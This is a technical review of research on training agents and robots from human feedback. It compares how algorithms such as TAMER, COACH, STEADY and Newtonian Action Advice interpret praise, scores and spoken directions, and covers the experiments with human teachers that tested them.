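In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 single steps by different dogs, using a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Feedback for the six-step lap added up to 1.20 on average. Thirty-six people gave feedback containing at least one cycle that a dog would have wanted to repeat, based on what those people said dogs prefer. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, found only one person whose feedback would have suited a reward-maximising dog.

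Not everyone gave policy labels. Fifteen people praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones, but another 16 tended to praise any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house. An algorithm like Advise would wrongly treat a praised step away from the house as correct. The researchers suggest that these 16 people may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path first, or may have expected it to recognise path and garden as types of ground.

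The slider mixed words with physical rewards and punishments, so the researchers ran the experiment again with 80 people. Half used a scale with only scolding and praise, and half used one that ran from shocks to biscuits. Cycles were about equally common in the two groups, occurring in 35 and 36 of the 40 people in each. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports the related result that people expected harmless punishments that carried a message to work as well as harmful ones.

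Ho and colleagues tested whether people would remove the cycles once a dog had learned the route. They showed 41 people a dog that improved over several simulated days and then behaved perfectly for seven. Praise for correct steps fell steadily but never reached zero. When the dog then walked the lap, the total feedback for the lap was no longer distinguishable from zero. In a shorter version with only two perfect days, 24 of 37 people still gave the lap a positive total. People's ratings of the dog's ability tracked its programmed skill, with an average correlation of 0.95.

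The last three experiments each had 180 participants, who all used the same five feedback buttons to train agents that actually learned. Four of the six learning algorithms maximised total feedback, while the other two inferred which actions the teacher considered correct, much as SABL and Advise do. People taught all six to stay on the path, but only the two that inferred correct actions reliably learned to enter the house, while the other four kept collecting praise along the way.

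All six reward maximisers learned the task from a simulated teacher that saved its largest reward for the house. People did not adjust their rewards this way, even when the agent kept walking past the house. In the first of these experiments, people gave more praise to the agents that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting the praise. Results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex instead of a dog.

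This is unusually direct evidence about how to interpret feedback, because live teachers used the same buttons and only the learner differed. It counts heavily against treating feedback as a reward to accumulate, at least in sessions of up to 100 steps, but not against TAMER, which does not choose actions to maximize future feedback.

### The same step, praised and criticised

If people use feedback to send a message, they could be commenting on the learner's progress instead of giving each action a fixed judgment. Several designers of SABL worked with Ho to test this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, the 2017 paper by MacGlashan and colleagues that introduced COACH.

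Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They were told that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good", and were shown an example of its behaviour. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

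Each person watched three walks and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50. The dog behaved as described on the first two walks. On the third, every dog took the alright route, whatever feedback it had received. The table shows how people rated the first step of that walk.

| Dog's behaviour on the first two walks | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
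| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The step was identical in all three cases, but people tended to praise it when it was an improvement and criticise it when it was not. Ratings from the group that had first seen bad behaviour differed significantly from those of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Earlier studies had found that praise tapers off during training. Tiredness among trainers would also produce that decline, but it cannot easily explain why praise would turn into criticism.

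The paper does not give the number of participants, and individual ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of 21 to 25 points. People had also been told how good the dog was, so their ratings may have been influenced by those labels as well as by the dog's behaviour. Either influence creates the same difficulty for a learning algorithm, because the sign of the feedback depended on something other than the state and the action.

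TAMER, SABL and Advise all treat feedback as independent of the learner's current behaviour. If a trainer praises an action and later criticises it, TAMER has to average the two signals or follow the more recent one. Advise keeps early praise for a mediocre move at full weight, as in the example of the rat and the chain.

SABL has the same difficulty with praise, and it has another when trainers praise less over time. Suppose Ann, the reward-focused trainer from the SABL example, praises one of two possible moves and then stays silent the next two times because the robot seems to have learned it. SABL's estimated probability that the move is correct rises to 95% after the praise, then falls to 33% after the two silences.

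Some feedback depends less on the learner's history. In the 2025 study *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10 as it tried to find matching cards in the game Set. Two facts about the robot's current choice, how many cards belonged to the solution and how many of the game's rules it satisfied, explained 84% of the variation in a typical person's scores, without any information about the robot's previous attempts.

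The figure probably depends heavily on the successes, which nearly always scored 10. People also knew that the robot would not learn during the session. The larger differences were between people. Seven gave significant weight only to the rules, nine only to the cards and 20 to both. An algorithm that allows for changing standards would still have to handle teachers who disagree about what counts as nearly right.

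### COACH and the person as critic

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is an actor-critic reinforcement learning algorithm. In such algorithms, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better or worse it turned out than expected. The actor uses this estimate to adjust the policy. MacGlashan and colleagues noticed that people's feedback behaves much like an advantage, so they replaced the critic with a person.

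The policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, θ. After the agent takes action a in state s and receives feedback f, COACH makes the update

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where π(s, a) is the probability of choosing that action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make it more likely. Positive feedback moves the policy in that direction, negative feedback moves it the opposite way, and silence leaves it unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) stops frequent actions from gaining an advantage merely because they receive more updates. The step size α has the same role as in TAMER.

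In an example with a second-best action, the robot is in the left-hand square of the middle row on the three-by-three board. A puddle in the centre square deducts 4 extra points. Going up reaches the dock in three moves and earns 7 points. Going down and around the edge takes five moves and earns 5. Going right, through the puddle, takes three moves and earns 3. The table shows the advantage of each move as the robot's habits change, assuming that the robot takes the best route afterwards without coming back through this square.

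| Robot's current habit | Average points | Up | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80%, up 10%, down 10% | 3.6 | +3.4 | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| Down 80%, up 10%, right 10% | 5.0 | +2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Up 80%, down 10%, right 10% | 6.4 | +0.6 | −1.4 | −3.4 |
| Always up | 7.0 | 0 | −2.0 | −4.0 |

A teacher whose feedback matched the advantage would praise going down while the robot usually walked through the puddle, but criticise going down once the robot usually went up. Praise for going up would fall from 3.4 to zero.

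Suppose the robot is still in its puddle phase and goes down, and the teacher gives +1.4. The robot's policy is a softmax, which gives each move a preference score and makes moves with higher scores more probable. With the learning rate α at 0.5, the update raises the chance of going down from 10% to 25% and lowers the chance of going right from 80% to 62%. Later, when the robot usually goes up, a rating of −1.4 for going down makes that move less likely again. Each rating only adjusts the current policy, so COACH does not have to decide whether going down is "correct".

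TAMER could learn the wrong behaviour from the same feedback. If it learned to predict 1.4 for going down and then stopped trying that move, the prediction would stay at 1.4. As praise for going up faded to 0.6, its prediction for going up would drop below 1.4, and the robot would go back to the detour.

COACH's basic update converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback equals the advantage on average. It also does so if the feedback equals the Q-value, because adding the same amount to the feedback for every action in a state does not change the average update. Encouragement therefore affects COACH less than it affects a reward maximiser. If a teacher adds 2 points of praise to every action the robot takes in a square, the extra praise cancels out over many visits.

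People's feedback matches the advantage only roughly. A dog that repeats its alright route has an advantage of zero, but people gave it −18.3. Perfect behaviour also has an advantage of zero, yet Ho and colleagues' participants were still praising it after a week. These mismatches may do little harm, because the criticism discourages a mediocre habit and the praise strengthens a good one. Teachers would need to know the agent's exact policy to calculate the advantage, so they estimate it from what they see. The dog ratings suggest that they can do this fairly well in a simple task.

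### Delayed comments and long memories

Like TAMER, the version of COACH for live use, Real-time COACH, allows for people's reaction time. It applies feedback to the action from d steps earlier and, to a lesser extent, to the actions before that, using an eligibility trace, e, which is a fading record of recent actions:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α × f × e

Here s and a are the state and action from d steps ago, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the record fades. When λ is 0, feedback affects only one action.

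In the robot experiment, d was 6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds, and the trainer could choose between two traces. Ordinary feedback of +1 or −1 used a λ of 0.95, which halves an action's share of the credit about every 0.45 seconds. A +4 button used a λ of 0.9999, which halves it about every four minutes, or slightly less. Pressing this button rewarded almost everything the robot had done since training began, so the trainer could approve of a whole sequence at once.

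Long traces have a drawback that the paper does not test. They credit earlier actions for later praise, so an action that prolongs the task can gain credit just because more praise follows. The harmless encouragement described above would then no longer cancel out, and positive reward cycles could return.

### Three simulated teachers

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning on an eight-by-five grid. The agent had to reach the far end of the bottom row without crossing the six squares in between. One simulated teacher gave "task" feedback: +5 at the goal, −1 for a forbidden square and 0 otherwise. Another gave "action" feedback, which added +1 for every move that matched an optimal policy. The third gave "improvement" feedback, equal to the advantage under the learner's current policy. They ran each combination of algorithm and feedback type 99 times.

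| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Fastest | Could fail to learn | Poor with no trace, reasonable with λ at 0.9 |
| Action | Performed poorly, avoiding the goal | Slightly better than COACH | Good |
| Improvement | Poor for most of training, with 14% of runs still failing after 100 attempts | Very poor at first, with 29% of runs never improving | Best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback that matched its assumptions. COACH was the only one that could handle all three types, although it needed a trace for task feedback. The comparison did not include SABL or Advise, and it used a simplified version of TAMER. According to the published formula, this version added each piece of feedback to a running total, whereas the original corrects a prediction of the feedback, so the result may not apply to TAMER as people normally use it.

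Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) dispute part of this account in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. They argue that COACH can settle on a poor policy when feedback is a programmed reward or a policy label of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. COACH ignores the discount factor γ, so it behaves as if later rewards counted in full. In their example, going left is worth about 14 points if later rewards count in full, and going right is worth about 10 almost immediately. Going right is better when γ is below 0.6, but COACH would go left. They agree that COACH should converge when feedback equals the advantage.

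Shah and colleagues' variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began, and does not decay the eligibility trace. They prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback, though possibly only to a locally optimal policy. In a ten-by-ten grid, E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three, whereas TAMER did badly with programmed reward and had difficulty with advantage feedback.

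The details of the feedback may explain why Q-learning's success with policy labels appears to contradict the 2017 result. The proof that Q-learning finds the target policy assumes that an agent following that policy earns 1 at every step forever. In the 2017 grid, reaching the goal ended the episode. With γ at 0.99, an agent next to the goal could earn 5 points by entering it, or a discounted total of about 50 by repeatedly stepping away and back.

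E-COACH's guarantee comes with two drawbacks. Its update is equivalent on average to that of REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for maximising total reward, so a teacher whose feedback creates positive reward cycles could teach it to repeat them. The γᵗ term also makes later feedback count for less. For a robot making 30 decisions a second with γ at 0.99, feedback given 15 seconds into an episode would have about 1% of the effect of feedback given at the start. E-COACH therefore suits short episodes better than the continuous training for which Real-time COACH was designed.

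### Training a robot in under two minutes

The 2017 paper also tested Real-time COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose to move forward or backward, turn left or right, or do nothing. The researchers designed image features that picked out a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. The trainer gave feedback with a Nintendo Wii controller and could not see what the robot's software detected.

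| Behaviour | What the robot had to do | COACH | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push–pull | Approach the ball when far away, back off when near | Learned | Learned |
| Hide | Back away from the ball when near, turn away when far | Learned | Learned |
| Ball following | Go to the ball | Learned | Learned |
| Alternate | Go back and forth between ball and cylinder | Learned | Failed |
| Cylinder navigation | Go to the cylinder after following the ball there | Learned | Failed |

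COACH learned each behaviour in under two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking it. For the alternating task, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and then turn away, and separately taught it to do the same with the cylinder. With both objects present, the robot went back and forth between them. For cylinder navigation, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and then pressed +4. The robot could then find the cylinder without the ball.

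TAMER tended to forget one behaviour while learning the next. In the alternating task, learning about the cylinder damaged what it had learned about the ball, and the robot drifted off course. TAMER failed the lure task because each button press can only reinforce very recent actions.

The researchers then built a case in which praise itself caused the forgetting. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever the ball was present and to move forward if it saw only the cylinder. They first used a burst of rapid rewards, which added up to a large number, to teach it to stay for the ball, and then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, but after they rewarded it once for staying, it moved forward.

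Suppose TAMER predicts feedback of 5 for staying and 3 for moving forward, and the trainer then gives +1 for staying. That is 4 less than predicted, so if α is 0.6, the prediction for staying falls to 5 − 0.6 × 4 = 2.6, and moving forward becomes the preferred action. Mild praise for staying has therefore turned TAMER away from it, whereas in COACH any positive feedback for staying makes staying more likely.

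The unlearning example exposes a weakness in how TAMER reads feedback, and it requires only a change in how strongly the teacher praises. The rest of the robot study is weaker evidence. The only trainer was a co-author, who deliberately used fading praise and larger rewards for larger improvements, the strategies COACH was built to exploit. The paper reports no repeated trials or success rates. COACH also had a button that could reward a long sequence, so its success with the lure is evidence for using a long trace as much as for reading feedback as an advantage.

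### From hand-made features to pixels

The TurtleBot relied on features hand-designed for a particular ball and cylinder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) replaced them with a neural network that learned from raw images in the video game Minecraft. As in Deep TAMER, people trained only part of the network. This took 10 to 15 minutes. They could give only +1, −1 or no feedback, so they could show whether an advantage was positive or negative but not how large it was.

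Deep COACH stores a short stretch of behaviour each time the person responds, and learns from these stretches repeatedly. Reusing scarce feedback usually makes sense, but policy-dependent feedback goes out of date. In the puddle example, the teacher said "good" to going down when the robot usually went right. If Deep COACH replays that feedback after the robot has learned to go up, it encourages a move the teacher would now criticise.

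The algorithm corrects for changes in the policy by multiplying each stored action's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was taken. But the robot moved down 10% of the time in both phases, so the ratio is 1 and the old praise counts in full. The correction accounts for changes in how often the robot chooses a move, but not for changes in the teacher's opinion of that move.

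According to the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), Deep COACH outperformed both Deep TAMER and the original COACH on every Minecraft behaviour tested, such as walking to a goal or around the edge of a room, and needed much less feedback. Deep TAMER learned all the behaviours but performed them less well. The original COACH failed to learn some of them, so reading feedback as an advantage was evidently not enough when the agent had to learn from pixels. Deep COACH's lead over Deep TAMER supports reading feedback as an advantage, but some of that lead could come from Deep COACH applying each press to a longer stretch of behaviour.

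## Good-or-bad buttons compared with a 0-to-10 scale

Unlike Deep COACH's +1 and −1, a scale from 0 to 10 lets trainers show how good or bad an action was. Many designers avoid scales because they expect the numbers to be noisy and hard to interpret. The step from 5 to 7, for instance, may feel different in size from the step from 3 to 5. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, measured how much noisier a scale really is. (This is a different Yu from the one who tested reward shaping in simulation.)

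### The same hundred clips, twice

A humanoid robot had to move its gripper over a green button and press it. The gripper could move left, right, forward, backward or down, usually by 4 to 5 centimetres. The researchers recorded six attempts by a partly trained Q-learning agent, three of them successful, and cut the recordings into 100 three-second clips, each showing one action.

Ninety workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged the clips. Half clicked "good" or "bad", and half chose a number from 0 to 10. The scale had no negative numbers because a minus sign would have shown people where "bad" begins. The workers then judged the same 100 clips again without being told the clips were repeats. Three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand did not notice the repetition.

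The next clip appeared only after the person had answered, so there were no missing answers to interpret or delays to correct for. The study took an average of 29 minutes 22 seconds with buttons and 29 minutes 56 seconds with the scale, a difference of less than 0.2 seconds per judgement. The scale evidently did not slow people down much when the robot waited for them. A live agent that acts several times a second would be a harder test of the scale.

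### How often people agreed with themselves

The middle column below shows the self-agreement that Yu and colleagues measured. For comparison, the last column shows how often someone would repeat an answer if they chose at random, with each answer equally likely.

| Format | Agreement between sessions | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 76.3% | 50% |
| Scale, exact match | 25.2% | 9% |
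| Scale, within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| Scale, within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

An exact match is a harsh standard for a scale, since a 7 followed by an 8 counts as a disagreement. With a tolerance of 2 points, the scale no longer differed significantly from the buttons. That tolerance is generous, because it counts a 4 and a 6 as the same answer even if the person meant "bad" by one and "good" by the other. But the buttons benefit even more from chance agreement. People do not use every answer equally often, so the last column is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the scale scores were at least moderately repeatable. The effect of the remaining inconsistency depends on the learning algorithm, since one that treats every point as meaningful will learn from the inconsistency too.

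People were not especially consistent with the buttons either. If each press is independently right with probability C, two presses on the same clip agree with probability C² + (1 − C)². Agreement of 76.3% then corresponds to a C of about 0.86, slightly higher than that of the moderate teacher in Griffith and colleagues' simulations. The true C could be lower, because someone who misjudges a clip once may misjudge it again, which raises agreement.

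### Changing standards and different people

Most people (74 of the 90) also became more generous or stricter overall, meaning that their average score moved by more than half a point or their share of "good" presses moved by more than 5 percentage points. Of these, 48 became more generous (23 button users and 25 scale users) and 26 became stricter (10 button users and 16 scale users).

After correction for the number of tests, the change was statistically significant for 15 of the 45 button users and 27 of the 45 scale users. Yu and colleagues take this as support for their prediction that scale feedback is less stable. But some of the gap probably comes from the test, because two buttons provide less information for detecting a change. Someone who pressed "good" for 50 clips in the first session would have to press it for about 64 in the second to reach significance, even before the correction.

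Neither COACH nor TAMER easily explains this drift. COACH allows feedback to change as the learner's behaviour changes, but the robot behaved identically in both sessions. People may have needed the first hundred clips to form an impression of how good the robot was, or they may have changed their minds about what deserved a 7.

Differences between people were larger still. On average, a button user's answers differed significantly from those of 58% of the other button users, and a scale user's from those of 84% of the other scale users. The test compared people's overall distributions of answers, not their answers to particular clips. If one person gives good moves a 9 and bad moves a 6, while another gives them a 6 and a 2, their answers count as different even though they agree about every move. An algorithm can correct for such differences by learning how each person uses the scale, which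 is easier than correcting for disagreement about which moves are good.

### Do the scores match what the algorithms want to learn?

Yu and colleagues compared people's answers with three learning targets. For TAMER, the target was an action's Q-value divided by the sum of the Q-values of all actions in that state. For policy shaping, it was the action's rank, with 0 for the worst, and for COACH, it was the action's advantage.

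The square beside the puddle, from the COACH example, shows how these differ. The last column assumes that the robot always goes up.

| Move | Q-value | Share of total | Rank | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 7 | 0.47 | 2 | 0 |
| Down | 5 | 0.33 | 1 | −2 |
| Right | 3 | 0.20 | 0 | −4 |

The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely each person's feedback followed the order of each target. The correlation is 1 when two orderings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers had predicted that scale feedback would match less well than button feedback, but they found no significant difference between the formats for TAMER's target (p = 0.97), policy shaping's (p = 0.75) or COACH's (p = 0.81).

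These three results are not fully independent. Within any one state, all three targets rank the actions in the same order, as in the table, if the Q-values sum to a positive number. The targets differ only in how they compare actions across states. A teacher who ranks actions well within each state will therefore tend to do well on all three.

The test also provides little evidence for or against COACH's central claim, that people judge an action against the learner's current behaviour. The learner in these clips was a partly trained agent, but the researchers' prediction concerned a fully trained policy.

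Rank correlation also puts the buttons at a disadvantage. If the target varies smoothly and half the presses are "good", even perfect button feedback cannot correlate with it above about 0.87, because two answers cannot capture a full ranking. The 0-to-10 scale has no such ceiling, so similar correlations for the two methods could mean that noise cancelled out the benefit of the scale's extra detail.

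Above all, the analysis compared how well the two formats matched a given target. It did not test the readings themselves, which would have required finding which target people's feedback matched best.

### Why a high p-value does not show that the formats are equal

A p-value of 0.97 means that if the formats were equal, a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur 97% of the time. Because the calculation assumes the formats are equal, it cannot prove that they are. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a high p-value shows only that the data would be unsurprising if there were no effect.

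The study was too small to reliably detect small differences. With 45 people per group, it had an 80% chance, by a standard calculation, of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how much people within a group vary). Even a p-value of 0.97 is compatible with a true difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations in either direction. Nobody knows whether a difference of that size would noticeably affect learning.

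An equivalence test can show that two things are practically the same. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual method, which is to choose the smallest difference that would matter and then test whether the data rule out differences that large in both directions. Halsey gives an invented example comparing the heart rate of deer when walking and when rutting, in which differences below 10 beats per minute are too small to matter. An ordinary test gives p = 0.245, which many researchers would report as "no difference". In one version of the example, two further tests rule out a difference of 10 beats in either direction, so "no difference" is roughly right. In another version, one of the two tests fails to rule out a difference that large, and the only sound conclusion is that more data are needed.

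Yu and colleagues found no evidence that scale feedback matches the learning targets less well than button feedback does. This is useful because many designers had assumed it would. But the study did not report an equivalence test, so the two formats could still differ.

### STEADY, a filter for scale scores

To make better use of the scores, the researchers developed STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics). It sorts each person's scores into approving and disapproving groups, based on how that person uses the scale, and gives each score a weight. The learning algorithm then receives a positive or negative number and needs no other changes.

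STEADY splits the first 20 scores into two groups at their average. It then tries each new score in both groups and keeps it in whichever one leaves the groups further apart. It measures this separation by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the scores in one group would have to move, on average, to match the other group. When the groups do not overlap, this distance is the difference between their averages.

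Suppose a lenient teacher has given eight scores: 5, 6, 6, 7, 9, 9, 10 and 10. Their average is 7.75, so the disapproving group is 5, 6, 6 and 7, which average 6, and the approving group is 9, 9, 10 and 10, which average 9.5. The teacher now gives a 7.

- In the approving group, the 7 would lower the average to 9, leaving the groups 3 points apart.
- In the disapproving group, it would raise the average to 6.2, leaving them 3.3 points apart.

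STEADY therefore treats the 7 as disapproval. An algorithm that subtracted 5 from every score would treat it as +2, or mild praise. If even bad moves get +2, a TAMER agent may keep choosing them over untried moves, for which it still predicts 0.

The weight, which the researchers call a confidence degree, depends on where the score falls within its group. Let A be the proportion of the group's distribution that lies between the averages of the two groups, and B the proportion between the group's own average and the new score. The weight is

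1 + A + B, if the score lies on the side away from the other group

1 − A + B, if it lies on the side facing the other group

For the 7, A is about 0.5. If the group follows a bell curve, B is about 0.36, so the weight is 0.86 and the agent receives −0.86. If the teacher had given a 5, the score would have fallen on the far side of the group, with a weight of 1.86, and the agent would have received −1.86.

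In the published formula, the weight on the side facing the other group rises as the score gets closer to that group, although such scores ought to be the most doubtful. When the groups are well separated, the weights run from about 0.5 to 1 on that side and from 1.5 to 2 on the far side. STEADY therefore works much like a four-level scale of strong approval, weak approval, weak disapproval and strong disapproval.

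Finally, if a new score lies within three standard deviations of both groups' averages, STEADY generally moves the lowest approving score into the disapproving group and the highest disapproving score into the approving group. This lets it correct some of its earlier sorting.

### What the trained agents did

Yu and colleagues trained 225 TAMER agents, each on one person's recorded feedback. Forty-five agents learned from the button presses and 180 from the scale scores, which the researchers processed in four ways, with 45 agents for each. All the agents started untrained and saw the clips in the same order. Each then attempted the task ten times on the real robot, where the total reward could range from −50 to 14.

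| Feedback the agent learned from | Average reward relative to STEADY |
|---|---|
| Scale scores filtered by STEADY | 0 |
| Buttons | −4.22 |
| Scale scores, with anything above 5 counted as "good" | −4.99 |
| Raw scale scores minus 5 | −5.12 |
| Scale scores, with anything above the average of the last 20 counted as "good" | −6.07 |

STEADY's lead over each alternative was statistically significant. Its 4.22-point lead over the good-or-bad buttons is about 7% of the possible range, or a little under half the 10 points for pressing the green button.

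The four sets of agents trained on scale scores learned from the same people's answers, so STEADY's lead over the raw scores comes from interpreting those answers differently. The study's closest comparison of formats alone is between the buttons and the raw scores. The buttons were ahead by 0.9 points, but the researchers did not report whether that difference was significant. The scale did better than the buttons only after filtering, and the button presses were not filtered, so STEADY's lead over the buttons could come from the richer format, the filter or both.

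The moving average probably did worst because it compares each score only with recent ones. If the robot has just made 20 good moves, it labels another good move "bad" when that move's score is slightly below their average. STEADY compares each score with all the earlier ones, but it would adapt slowly if a teacher's standards changed. The study does not show how much of STEADY's advantage comes from sorting the scores better and how much from weighting them.

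The researchers also designed STEADY after studying these 45 people's scores, then tested it on the same scores. A filter designed this way can work less well for other people, so it needs a test with a new group. The task was easy enough for almost anyone to judge, and the clips came from a robot that did not respond to feedback. The researchers tested only one learning algorithm, TAMER. They expect the result to extend to harder tasks and to other algorithms that use button feedback, but they did not test STEADY with policy shaping, SABL or COACH. They also acknowledge that one repetition within half an hour cannot show how feedback changes over longer periods.

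### Later work on scales

There is little sign that the study by Yu and colleagues has been directly replicated. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies, published between 2020 and 2025, in which people trained robots. Yu and colleagues' study is the only one it cites on noise in button and scale feedback.

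Their own virtual-reality experiment suggests that asking for a judgement after every clip may produce some answers that mean very little. People gave feedback on how a robot moved around them, either when the system asked or whenever they chose. Feedback they volunteered was related to how safe they later said they had felt, but feedback given on request showed no clear relationship.

Members of the team behind STEADY soon became more sceptical about scales. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) call comparisons based on scale scores unreliable, citing the 2023 study. They compared ordinary scores from 0 to 100 with progress scores, which use the same scale to rate how much of the task the robot has completed. Eighteen people gave each kind of score to recordings of a robot making tea. In one recording, the robot dropped the cup at the start and carried on without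 it. At the last step, the average ordinary score was 91, almost the same as for a perfect performance, while the average progress score was 23.

People giving ordinary scores apparently judged only the latest movement. That fits TAMER's assumption that feedback concerns recent actions, but the final score would be misleading if an algorithm used it to rate the whole attempt. The wording of the question therefore matters as well as the number of possible answers. People also agreed more closely about progress, although the difference was clear in only two of the four recordings that contained mistakes. The study did not train any agents, so it does not show which scores are better for learning.

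Live ratings are as unstable as ratings of clips. In the data behind *Pref-GUIDE*, people gave very different ratings to nearly identical behaviour at different points in a session. To deal with this, STEADY sorts each person's scores into two groups. *Pref-GUIDE* uses a moving window of only about 5 seconds of ratings and counts nearly equal ratings as ties. Agents did worse when the researchers removed either the window or the tie rule. Even with both, the method did slightly worse in the treasure hunt than raw ratings did when it learned from each of the 50 participants separately, so a filter that helps with careful raters may not help with everyone.

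Consistent scores can also train an agent badly. Georgiou and colleagues turned each of their 36 participants' scoring habits in the card game Set into a formula, then used each formula to train a neural network on ten million simulated boards. The formulas were consistent and all came from people trying to teach the same task, yet on new boards the networks found the right cards between 3.2% and 100% of the time, compared with 1.8% for guessing. The main difference between the formulas was how they gave partial credit for wrong answers. Filtering out inconsistent scores would not have helped, because the formulas produced none.

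## Judging an action compared with naming the right one

With buttons and scales, the teacher judges a move the agent has already made. A teacher can also name the move the agent should make, as in "go left". Researchers call judgements critique or evaluative advice, and named moves action advice or informative advice. An algorithm can treat either as a policy label, but a named move usually narrows down the right choice much further.

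Suppose a robot is in a square with four possible moves, exactly one of which is correct, and each is equally likely to be the right one. It goes left, and the teacher says "wrong". Three moves remain, whereas "go right" would have identified the correct move immediately. With a flawless teacher, the robot needs an average of 2.25 judgements to find the correct move, but only one recommendation. With eight possible moves, it needs about 4.4 judgements. With two moves, a judgement is as informative as a recommendation, because rejecting one move identifies the other as correct.

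The difference in information between naming the right move and judging a move can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. If four moves are equally likely to be right, naming the right one provides log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Judging a move that the robot picked at random provides 0.81 bits on average, because the answer is usually "wrong", which rules out only one move.

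The advantage remains even if the teacher makes mistakes. The table shows what the robot should believe after one message from a teacher who is right 80% of the time.

| Message | Probability that this move is correct | Probability for each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 8% | 31% |
| "Correct" | 57% | 14% |
| "Do this one" | 80% | 7% |

A recommendation can also prevent a mistake, which a judgement comes too late to do, but the teacher has to know the right move and name it before the agent acts.

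Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, measured how demanding such formats are. They asked 72 online workers to land a simulated spacecraft with the keyboard and to give a thumbs up or down to recorded landings. During both tasks, the workers also had to press a key whenever a circle turned pink. They reacted more slowly while flying than while judging, which suggests that flying took more of their attention. But they did not rate flying as significantly more effort, and it was their favourite of the four formats in the study. In an image captioning task, another 72 people preferred giving a thumbs up or down to writing captions themselves. So people do not always find it more unpleasant to show the agent what to do than to judge it, though flying a whole landing is a bigger task than naming one move.

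### A push in the right direction

Krening and Feigh designed the algorithm in *Newtonian Action Advice* for spoken directions, which act like a push on the agent. The agent immediately moves in the direction the teacher names and continues for S steps, when "friction" stops it and ordinary reinforcement learning takes over. The designer sets S by multiplying the agent's steps per second by the desired number of seconds between instructions. Krening and Feigh suggest starting with 2 to 8 seconds.

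The agent also saves the direction for each new square where it follows that direction, and follows it again whenever it returns to the square. If the teacher later gives a different direction there, the new one replaces the old. Policy shaping instead adds up all the labels it has received.

Persistence can teach the robot a bad action. If S is 5 and the teacher says "down" in the top left corner of the three-by-three board, the robot moves down twice and then pushes against the wall for three steps. It has now saved "down" for the bottom left corner as well, and will push against the wall on every visit until the teacher intervenes.

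Krening and Feigh tested the algorithm in Radiation World, a game in which the agent has to find an injured person and bring them to the exit while avoiding radiation. With S at 5, a program gave only two instructions, "down" and then "right", and the agent took the shortest route, 10 steps, from the first game onwards. Four instructions produced a 12-step route that stayed away from the radiation. These results are impressive for so few instructions, but an S of 5 suited this map because the shortest route was exactly five steps down and five to the right.

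Another program had advice for every square and gave it on a random 20% of steps. The agent did better at first with S at 5 than with S at 1, but later did worse because it kept walking into walls. Krening and Feigh point out that a person would have noticed and corrected this quickly. If they had relied on the simulation alone, they might have rejected a setting that works well with people.

They also converted the program's advice into critique for a policy shaping agent, approving a move if it matched the advice and rejecting it otherwise. The policy shaping agent received critique on 98% of steps but learned more slowly than a Newtonian Action Advice agent that received directions on 20%. Some of this gap probably arose because the program never gave bad advice, which favored an agent that always obeyed over one that treated each label as uncertain evidence.

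### Twenty-four people train both agents

In the human experiment, 24 people aged 18 to 62 trained both agents by voice, half starting with each. They stopped when the agent was doing what they wanted or when they had had enough. They advised the Newtonian Action Advice agent with four words: "up", "down", "left" and "right". They could praise or criticise the policy shaping agent in their own words, and software sorted the comments into positive and negative.

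The Newtonian agents earned a higher average reward (p < 0.001), took fewer steps per game (p = 0.004) and needed less training time (p < 0.001). People also found them less frustrating (p = 0.005), more intelligent, quicker to respond and clearer about how they used the instructions. The number of instructions did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.26).

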